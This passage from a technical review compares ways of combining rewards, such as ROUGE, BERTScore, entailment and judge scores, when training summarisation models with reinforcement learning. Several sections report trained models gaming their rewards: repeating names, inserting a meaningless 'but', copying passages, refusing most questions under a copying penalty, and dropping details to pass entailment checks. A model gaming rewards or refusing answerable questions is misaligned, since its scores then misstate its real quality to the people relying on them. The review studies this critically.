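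Someone still has to choose what share of batches each reward gets. *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) automated this choice with a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that tries several options and learns which work best. In the simpler of two versions, the bandit picks a reward for the next stretch of training, then receives as feedback the average improvement across all the scores on validation data. *DORB* tested the method on writing questions and turning data into sentences, but not on summarisation. Human ratings of relevance, out of 5, rose from 4.40 with plain alternation to 4.56 on the first task, and from 4.68 to 4.79 on the second. The method needs a validation run before every choice.

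### Standardising each score separately

The calculation in the last column of the job-losses table has become common in work with GRPO. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* gives it as

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the component's mean in the group and ε is one millionth, to prevent division by zero. That paper combines BERTScore with scores for format, match to the video and usefulness of the model's reasoning. The first two have weights of 1 and the others 0.8. MO-GRPO uses the same formula with equal weights.

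GDPO also standardises the resulting sums over the whole batch, so that adding components does not make the updates larger. GDPO's designers had noticed that GRPO loses information when components are pass-or-fail checks. In a group of two, GRPO gives the better output the same advantage whether it passes one more check than the other or two more. Standardising each check separately doubles the advantage in the second case. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation scored 29.3%, and none of the outputs had the correct format.

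In the Japanese translation task, MO-GRPO kept BLEURT at 0.66 and readability at 0.69, both slightly above the starting model's scores. GPT-4o-mini chose MO-GRPO's translations over the starting model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for GRPO's. Fixing the faulty reward component could work nearly as well. When Ichihara and colleagues trained the same model to translate into Chinese, 69% of GRPO's outputs were not in Chinese. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language cut this to 1%, and GPT-4o-mini then chose GRPO's translations over the starting model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO's.

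Standardisation corrects the scale of a score but not errors in the score itself. If the illustrative BERTScores from earlier replace the invented semantic scores, B has an advantage of +1.57 and A has one of −2.35, because both components score the false sentence higher than the paraphrase.

As in GRPO with a single reward, standardising also amplifies noise in a component that barely varies. For example, semantic scores of 0.931, 0.930, 0.930 and 0.929 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that, other things being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), which uses GDPO, relies on ε to stabilise scores that are nearly constant. In the example above, an ε of one millionth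 would shrink the standardised scores by only 0.14%, too little to help.

One alternative is to divide by a fixed standard deviation, estimated before training. Ichihara and colleagues found that this also prevented the readability score from dominating the combined reward. It should amplify less noise, since a group whose rewards differ only slightly would keep small advantages. But it requires a separate pass over the data, and the researchers found that the right values differed between types of text.

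The designer may not want equal influence either, since a summary's faithfulness probably matters more than its exact length. Standardised scores still need weights to reflect that. The influence of similar scores also adds up. If a reward standardises ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and an entailment score, three of its four components measure overlap. *CorrGRPO* (2026) takes correlations between rewards into account, but when added to GDPO it multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same number, which changes the size of the update but not the balance between components.

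Conflicting rewards can cancel out. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen to follow instructions using two rewards, a reward model that tends to favour long answers and a score for matching the reference's length. They found that MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, with the reward model's score moving from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. They regard this as the right outcome when both rewards matter, but it also means the training achieved very little.

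### Rewarding the weakest score, or the product

To balance the rewards more directly, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, tried rewarding only the lowest of a summary's four UniEval scores. A model then cannot make up for poor consistency with excellent fluency. The method requires scores on comparable scales, which UniEval provides because one model produces all four. In the job-losses example, ROUGE-L is lower than the semantic score for every sample, so using the minimum would leave out the semantic score.

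Their other method computes a separate gradient for each score. If the gradients $g_p$ and $g_q$ point in conflicting directions, meaning that $g_p \cdot g_q < 0$, it removes the conflicting part:

$$g_p \leftarrow g_p - \frac{g_p \cdot g_q}{\lVert g_q \rVert^2}\, g_q$$

An update for fluency then no longer works directly against consistency. But the method must compute and compare a gradient for every component, which Song and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for large language models.

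Song and colleagues multiply the scores instead, after subtracting the group's lowest value from each and adding 0.1 so that no factor is zero. For a given total, a product is largest when its factors are equal, so this rule favours balanced summaries more than a sum does. For the four job-losses summaries, it lowers the false sentence's advantage from +0.73 to +0.43. The product still depends on the spread of each score, because the ROUGE-L factor ranges from 0.10 to 0.66 and the semantic factor only from 0.10 to 0.16.

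### Setting requirements instead of weights

Faithfulness and length are often requirements for a summary, and doing well on one does not make up for failing the other. The most direct way to express this is a gate, which gives one reward only if another score reaches a threshold. Suppose the four summaries receive their ROUGE-L score as reward only if their semantic score is at least 0.92. B falls short and gets zero, and the advantages become −0.10 for A, −1.25 for B, −0.20 for C and +1.55 for D.

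The threshold can greatly affect the advantages. At 0.94, D also fails and its advantage falls from +1.55 to −1.00, while A and C now have positive advantages. A gate also depends heavily on the scorer's accuracy, because a false summary that just passes keeps its full ROUGE reward.

In their mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues tried giving the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. They could check each answer against a known solution, whereas a similar condition in summarisation would usually depend on an entailment score, which is an estimate.

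A strict gate leaves the model little to learn from if most samples fail. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model on a reward that became zero after any serious violation, such as a collision. Its overall driving score on real scenes fell from 0.65 to 0.61. With an equal-weight sum, the score was even lower, at 0.45.

They did better with learned penalties, which raised the score to 0.77. This approach sets a limit $\alpha_i$ on the average of each cost $c_i$, such as the share of repeated phrases, and looks for

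$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \ \mathbb{E}[r] - \sum_i \lambda_i\left(\mathbb{E}[c_i] - \alpha_i\right)$$

Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ is a weight that grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. With GRPO, Girgis and colleagues recommend standardising the reward and costs separately before applying the multipliers. Otherwise the spread of each component distorts the penalties, just as it distorts fixed weights.

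Chan, Wang and King (2021), in *Controllable Summarization with Constrained Markov Decision Process*, had already applied learned penalties to summarisation. They rewarded BERTScore, set the limit on repeated three-word phrases to zero, and added a constraint on length or another property that the user could request. For length control, the version based on DistilGPT2, a small pretrained model, produced these results on CNN/Daily Mail:

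| Training | ROUGE-1 | Summaries in the requested length range |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 39.28 | 50.7% |
| BERTScore with tuned, fixed penalties | 41.46 | 69.7% |
| BERTScore with learned penalties | 41.72 | 70.1% |

Learned penalties did only slightly better than fixed ones, so the main benefit was not having to search for the weights. Nearly 30% of the summaries still missed the requested range. The penalties also kept growing throughout training, because a multiplier can never shrink when the limit is zero and the cost cannot be negative.

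Chan and colleagues' model met some requirements without serving their purpose. When they required summaries to contain the answers to questions about particular people or places, the model repeated the names. When they limited copying from the article, it inserted "but" into copied passages to break them up, even where there was no contrast. They added a constraint against each behaviour.

Constraints can also handle requirements that a sum of rewards cannot express, such as keeping summaries within a range of lengths. *L3Ms* (2024) points out that a reward for length and a reward for brevity cancel exactly when averaged. With separate lower and upper limits instead, the models in that paper kept their average length within the required range.

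The limit usually applies to the average, though, so individual summaries can still break it. *LACONIC* (2026) deliberately limits the average length of a model's answers so that hard problems can have longer ones. If summaries must average 50 words, half could have 20 words and half 80. Using an average is a more serious weakness for faithfulness, because a model that gets nearly all the easy articles right could meet a limit of 5% false summaries even if it gets many of the difficult ones wrong.

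## Do combined rewards produce better summaries?

Adding ROUGE to a BERTScore reward can raise both scores. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* found this on CSDS, a collection of Chinese customer-service dialogues with summaries. Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained with supervised fine-tuning, then with GRPO using four sampled summaries per dialogue. The fullest version of the reward weighted BERTScore at 1, the average of three ROUGE scores at 0.5, and a score for matching the reference's length at 0.3.

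| Training | ROUGE-L, 3B | BERTScore, 3B | ROUGE-L, 7B | BERTScore, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 43.40 | 76.58 | 44.05 | 77.29 |
| BERTScore reward | 41.85 | 83.10 | 42.35 | 83.42 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE | 48.90 | 83.22 | 49.75 | 83.50 |
| BERTScore, ROUGE and length | 49.20 | 83.28 | 50.05 | 83.58 |

With BERTScore as the only reward, the 3B model's BERTScore rose by 6.5 points and its ROUGE-L fell by 1.6. Adding ROUGE to the reward then raised ROUGE-L by 7 points without lowering BERTScore. Li and colleagues' combined reward also did well on both scores in 2019. Many summaries seem to have about the same BERTScore, and the ROUGE reward favours the ones that use more of the reference's words.

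It is unclear whether readers would prefer those summaries, because nobody judged their quality and the scores in the table are all part of the full reward. The paper also has no version trained on ROUGE alone, so its results don't show how much BERTScore contributed. In the T5 experiments by Ramamurthy and colleagues, a reward using only ROUGE also raised BERTScore.

### Adding a judge's score

In the same paper, the researchers tested a further reward component, a judge model's score, on SAMSum, a collection of short English chats. The judge scored each summary for covering the key information (40% of the score), conveying implied attitudes and motives (30%), faithfulness (20%) and conciseness (10%). This score had the same weight as BERTScore. The researchers trained Qwen3 with and without the judge's score, and tested the model with and without "thinking", where it writes out its reasoning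 before the summary.

| Mode | Reward | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Faithfulness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | BERTScore, ROUGE, length | 45.86 | 72.64 | 0.666 | 0.444 |
| | the same and the judge's mark | 44.73 | 70.34 | 0.796 | 0.556 |
| Thinking | BERTScore, ROUGE, length | 47.58 | 74.67 | 0.685 | 0.488 |
| | the same and the judge's mark | 46.43 | 73.32 | 0.835 | 0.668 |

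Faithfulness here is the share of a summary's claims that a separate classifier labels as supported by the dialogue. The preference score comes from WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements. No people rated the summaries, although the paper sometimes calls this score "human preference". Adding the judge's mark to the reward raised both measures while ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell, which is further evidence that a better summary can have a lower BERTScore.

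Neither evaluator supplied the reward, so these gains are more convincing than a rise in the reward would be. But the paper reports no supervised-only model on SAMSum, so readers cannot tell whether the overlap and BERTScore rewards had already made faithfulness better or worse before the judge's mark was added. The human references scored 0.755 for faithfulness, higher than either model trained without the judge.

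Some of the paper's numbers also look wrong. Its tables give each of six GPT models the same ROUGE and BERTScore figures, to two decimal places, on CSDS, which is in Chinese, and SAMSum, which is in English. At least one set must be a mistake, so the comparisons with GPT are best ignored. Three of the four gains from the judge's mark are also suspiciously round for figures reported to four decimal places (0.1300, 0.1500 and 0.1800). The results need to be replicated before anyone relies on their size.

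### Does a second component improve on ROUGE alone?

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* does include a model trained on ROUGE without the topic score used in its combined reward. Both versions also had a length score. For the topic score, a 7-billion-parameter model lists the main topics of each source document and of the summary, and the score compares the topics' embeddings. It is high when the summary covers the sources' topics and adds few others.

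Adding the topic score raised ROUGE-1 from 41.4 to 43.5 on Multi-News and from 35.2 to 36.2 on Multi-XScience. BERTScore rose from 84.9 to 85.7 on Multi-News and from 84.9 to 85.2 on Multi-XScience. These are averages over two trained models with three random seeds each, so they are more reliable than a single run. The topic score does not use the reference, yet adding it made the summaries more similar to the references, perhaps because it gave the model a clearer signal about which content to select.

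GPT-4.1 also compared pairs of summaries for 100 examples from each dataset, with each pair shown in both orders. Models trained with and without the ROUGE component were each compared with the same supervised model, but the combined reward was not compared with ROUGE alone. On Multi-News, the topic-only model won 60.5% of comparisons and the model with both components won 74.5%. On Multi-XScience, the figures were 86.5% and 84.5%. ROUGE therefore seems to have helped on news and made little difference on scientific text. The supervised model was a weak opponent on Multi-XScience, where it lost to the untrained model in 80% of comparisons.

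### When each reward keeps its own score

Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, make a stronger claim for combined rewards, but their results do not test it. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small network to control how the model picks words. At each step, the network sets the temperature, which determines how random the choice is, and the share of the total probability from which the model may draw words.

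Half the weight in the reward went to ROUGE-L. The other terms were:

- A penalty for departing from an ideal length, with a weight of 0.2.
- A bonus for using the source's longer words, with a weight of 0.1.
- A penalty if more than 30% of the words were repeats.
- A deduction of 0.05 if the summary had no sentence-ending punctuation.

On BookSum, a collection of book chapters and their summaries, this raised the average reward for a 2-billion-parameter Granite model from 0.147 with greedy decoding to 0.277, an increase of 88%. The researchers then tried different versions of the reward on scientific articles. Four of them gave these results:

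| Reward | Greedy | Fixed temperature | Learned settings | Gain over greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L only | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 7% |
| ROUGE-L, length and repetition | 0.335 | 0.400 | 0.448 | 34% |
| All terms, with a softer repetition penalty | 0.431 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 17% |
| All terms | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | 60% |

Each row measures success with a different reward, so the gains are not directly comparable across rows. Greedy decoding does not use the reward, but its score still ranges from 0.158 to 0.431 because the scale changes. This weakens Bhardwaj and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the small gain in the top row, that overlap alone is not enough.

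Percentage gains also depend on where a scale begins. The researchers rescaled the raw total to run from 0 to 1:

$$r = \frac{\text{raw} - \text{min}}{\text{max} - \text{min}}$$

Suppose two summaries have raw totals of 0.10 and 0.20. Rescaling with limits of 0 and 1 leaves these totals unchanged, so the second summary scores 100% higher than the first. Rescaling with limits of −1 and 1 gives the same two summaries scores of 0.55 and 0.60, so the second scores only 9% higher.

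A combined reward can also rise for reasons that have little to do with content, such as a better length or a final full stop. The researchers don't report scoring every version's output on one common measure or having people compare the outputs, and they would need one of these to show that a combined reward produces better summaries. The network also may not have learned much. With a small Qwen model on WikiHow, a set of how-to articles, the learned settings scored 79% higher than greedy decoding, although their average reward fell by 44% between the start and end of training.

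### A case where adding ROUGE did not help

In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) used the same outside judges to compare three rewards, which were ROUGE, an embedding score and the two combined. Their model explained answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. It trained first on textbooks and worked explanations, then with GRPO, which sampled six explanations per question. To calculate the embedding reward, they took the cosine similarity between the model's explanation and a tutor's, subtracted the similarity expected of a typical text in the dataset, and multiplied the result by four. Every version also received rewards for the correct answer, the required format and a written chain of reasoning.

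Three language models compared the explanations in pairs, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of *d* points corresponds to a winning probability of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The model trained with the embedding reward had the highest rating, 1554. Adding ROUGE-L to the reward lowered the rating to 1542. The model trained with ROUGE-L but without the embedding score reached 1507, and the baseline 1467. At these ratings, the embedding model would beat the ROUGE model in about 57% of comparisons and the combined model in 52%. The difference between the embedding and combined models could easily be chance, so it does not establish that ROUGE did harm, but it suggests that ROUGE added nothing useful to the embedding score.

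Pappone and colleagues added the reward components without weights and acknowledge that those with wider ranges could have more influence. Different weights might have changed the ranking. The task also matters because a tutor can explain the same answer in many ways, so overlap with one tutor's wording may be less informative than overlap with a reference summary of a news article. On a separate set of reasoning questions, the embedding and ROUGE versions were almost equally accurate, at 58.1% and 58.0%, so the judges' preference probably reflects the quality of the explanations more than that of the answers.

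### Checking the facts in radiology reports

An embedding score was of no use to Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*. They trained a model to summarise chest X-ray reports and found that BERTScore and similar metrics, developed mostly on web and news text, worked poorly on radiologists' language. They used a fact checker instead. A rule-based program reads a summary and records whether it reports each of several conditions, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. The factual reward is the share of these entries that match the entries for the reference:

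$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\left[v_i = \hat{v}_i\right]$$

where *m* is the number of entries, and $v_i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ are the entries for the reference and the model's summary.

One of the paper's examples shows why such a check is useful. The reference reports a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and fluid on both sides. A summary that says there is no pneumothorax has a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while a correct paraphrase has 0.44. But adding the factual reward may not rank the correct paraphrase higher. If the program checks nine entries and the false summary gets one wrong, its factual reward is still 8/9, or 0.89. With equal weights, the totals are 1.66 for the false summary and 1.44 for the correct paraphrase. The factual reward would need about three times the weight of ROUGE-L for the correct paraphrase to score higher.

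The researchers used self-critical training on reports from two hospitals and kept the supervised loss throughout. Factual F1, calculated over the whole test set, measures how well the model's summaries agree with the references about which conditions are present.

| Reward | Stanford: ROUGE-L | Stanford: factual F1 | Rhode Island: ROUGE-L | Rhode Island: factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
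| ROUGE-L | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Factual | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

ROUGE alone produced most of the gain in factual F1. The combined reward led to higher factual F1 than ROUGE alone and more word overlap than the factual reward alone, but it was not the best on either measure.

The radiology setting may explain why ROUGE helped so much. Radiologists have standard names for most conditions, so a summary that leaves one out usually overlaps less with the reference. The supervised model also overused the phrase "no significant interval change", which appeared in 34% of its Stanford summaries but only 17% of the radiologists' own. With the combined reward, the model's figure fell to 24%. When the reference reports a condition, the phrase scores low on both rewards because it matches few of the reference's words and none of its positive findings.

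Two radiologists then compared summaries of 50 Stanford reports without knowing which system had written them. They rated the combined-reward summary more factually correct than the supervised one in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%. Overall, they preferred the combined-reward summary in 48% and the supervised one in 28%. They rated the supervised summary more fluent in 33% and less fluent in 7%. They did not rate the model trained on ROUGE alone, so their ratings cannot show whether adding the factual reward helped. Factual F1 cannot show this either, because it is computed with the same program that supplied the reward.

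### Can a reader answer questions from the summary?

Scialom and colleagues replaced most of the ROUGE reward with a test of whether a question-answering model could answer questions about the article from the summary. They made each question by hiding a name in one of the article's sentences, and the model tried to recover the name from the summary. They scored how closely its answer matched the hidden name and how much probability it gave to the correct answer, and neither score needs a reference summary.

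To choose weights, the researchers fitted a formula to the ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected for readability and relevance:

$$r = 0.858 \times \text{ROUGE-L} + 2.274 \times \text{confidence} + 0.641 \times \text{answer F1}$$

They trained one model with these weights, another with equal weights and a third on ROUGE-L alone. Three English speakers then rated, on a scale of 1 to 10, summaries of 50 other CNN/Daily Mail articles.

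| Reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

This is the strongest evidence from human ratings in this report that a combined reward can beat ROUGE alone. The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest ROUGE-L but by far the lowest readability, and its summaries often began sensibly and became meaningless as they went on. When the combined reward used fitted weights, readability was about the same as after supervised training and relevance was 0.4 higher. Equal weights gave ROUGE a larger share of the reward, and readability was a full point lower than with the fitted weights.

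Part of the gap may come from the supervised loss, which had half the total weight in the runs with questions. The ROUGE run followed the set-up of Paulus and colleagues, and if it also used their weighting, the supervised loss had only 0.16%. No model was trained on questions alone, so the experiment cannot show whether ROUGE helped.

The questions need no reference summaries, so the researchers could also train on articles without them. When half the training data consisted of the test articles, without their reference summaries, relevance rose to 6.80 and readability was 6.89. This would be legitimate in practice, since the articles to be summarised are always available, but it makes comparison with the other models less direct.

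### Entailment rewards and the pull towards saying less

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded entailment by the article, without ROUGE, and relied on a KL penalty to preserve the other qualities of a supervised summariser:

$$r(y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

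A larger α keeps the policy closer to its starting model. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on XSum, whose one-sentence references often contain details missing from the article. For 100 articles, three people rated each summary by answering yes or no to whether the article supported it, whether it captured the main content and whether it was concise.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Length in tokens | Supported | Main content | Concise |
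|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 37.6 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Entailment, α = 0.2 | 37.3 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
| Entailment, α = 0.1 | 34.8 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |
| Human references | – | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% |

(The two entailment runs also used different sampling temperatures, so α may not account for the whole difference between them.)

The summaries improved on all three human measures as they became less similar to the references. Adding ROUGE to the reward would have worked against this improvement, because ROUGE rewards overlap with the references, and fewer than a quarter of those were fully supported.

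The summaries also became shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary had changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. For example, in a summary about two astronauts, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". XSum's raters seem to have liked such changes, but the lost details might matter more in a longer summary.

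The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, took this much further and wrote summaries half as long as the references. The share of the largest model's words that also occurred in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the passages it copied remained very short.

Copying is a greater risk when the sources are long. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* reports that, on its data, an entailment metric sometimes scored an untrained model's summaries higher than the human references. These summaries closely followed the first paragraph of a source, so their sentences were well supported, but they did not combine information from several documents.

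### What has followed since

Recent work has found that penalties against copying can produce other faults. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to write long answers from retrieved passages, which resembles summarisation but starts from a question. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported. If ρ is the share of sentences copied from the passages, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and original sentences that pass the check, the reward is

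$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of original ones. At those rates, a model could raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 by copying everything, without becoming any more accurate in its own words. Training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward had the following effects on ASQA, a set of questions that require long answers:

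| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty led the model to refuse nearly two-thirds of the questions. Both versions still had a higher reward than the untrained model.

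Pham and colleagues then rewarded a sentence only if the model had written it in its own words, it added information beyond the question, and the passages supported it. GRPO compared each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence could no longer benefit from the good sentences around it. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the error rate of original sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46%. These measurements came from models that had not supplied the reward. However, two language-model judges rated the resulting answers only about as good overall as those of the untrained models, and they did not prefer answers from any of the other training methods to those of the untrained models either.

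*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combines metrics without weighting them. For each document, the method generates two similar summaries, scores both with an embedding metric and an entailment metric, and keeps the pair only if the same summary scores higher on both metrics. The model then trains on the remaining pairs with DPO. Because only the order of the scores counts, it does not matter that one metric varies more than the other.

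ROUGE-L and the invented semantic score, which detects the false verb, agree on only one of the six possible pairs of the four job-loss summaries. Both rank "the company cut jobs" above "the company added 500 jobs". Training on that pair would make the false sentence less likely, but the rule discards the other five pairs. If the illustrative BERTScores replace the semantic scores, however, both metrics rank the false sentence above "the firm laid off 500 workers", and the filter keeps the mistake because it can remove only errors that the metrics don't share.

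Ye and colleagues report consistent gains in factual accuracy for models ranging from BART (406 million parameters) to a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters. They tested the models with ChatGPT and with AlignScore and FactCC, two factuality metrics they had not used to choose the pairs.

Song and colleagues also report that multiplying a summary's scores for different qualities gave higher overall results than ordinary GRPO and balanced those qualities better. Their 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as GPT-4 while writing shorter summaries. But the reward was built from ratings of those same qualities, so human evaluators would need to confirm the advantage.

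### Which studies used an independent evaluator?

An evaluator that is not part of the reward can show whether a combined reward improves on ROUGE only if it compares a model trained on the combined reward with one trained on ROUGE alone.

| Study | Evaluator outside the reward | What it compared with the combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Overlap Metrics* | two models, on SAMSum only | the same reward without the judge's mark |
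| *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* | GPT-4.1 | supervised training |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | none | – |
| Pappone and colleagues | three language models | ROUGE alone and embeddings alone |
| Zhang, Merck and colleagues | two radiologists | supervised training and human summaries |
| Scialom and colleagues | three readers | ROUGE alone and supervised training |

Only two of these studies compare a combined reward with ROUGE alone, and the combined reward did better in both. Neither combined ROUGE with BERTScore, and only the study by Scialom and colleagues used human judges and actual summaries. But in that study, the model trained on ROUGE alone had failed so badly that almost any working alternative would have beaten it.

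Only Pappone and colleagues used outside judges to directly test the opposite question, whether ROUGE improves a reward that already contains a semantic score. The judges gave slightly lower ratings when the reward included ROUGE, but the difference is too small to answer the question.

Independent evaluation matters because the model that supplies the reward can greatly overestimate how many summaries are supported. In the XSum experiment, the entailment classifier used for the reward rated 94.7% of the summaries from the α = 0.1 run as supported, while human evaluators rated 56.6% as supported. The two were closer on the improvement over supervised training, which was 31 percentage points by the classifier's ratings and 29 by the human ratings. With α = 0.2, however, the gain was 19 points by the classifier's ratings and 12 by the human ratings.
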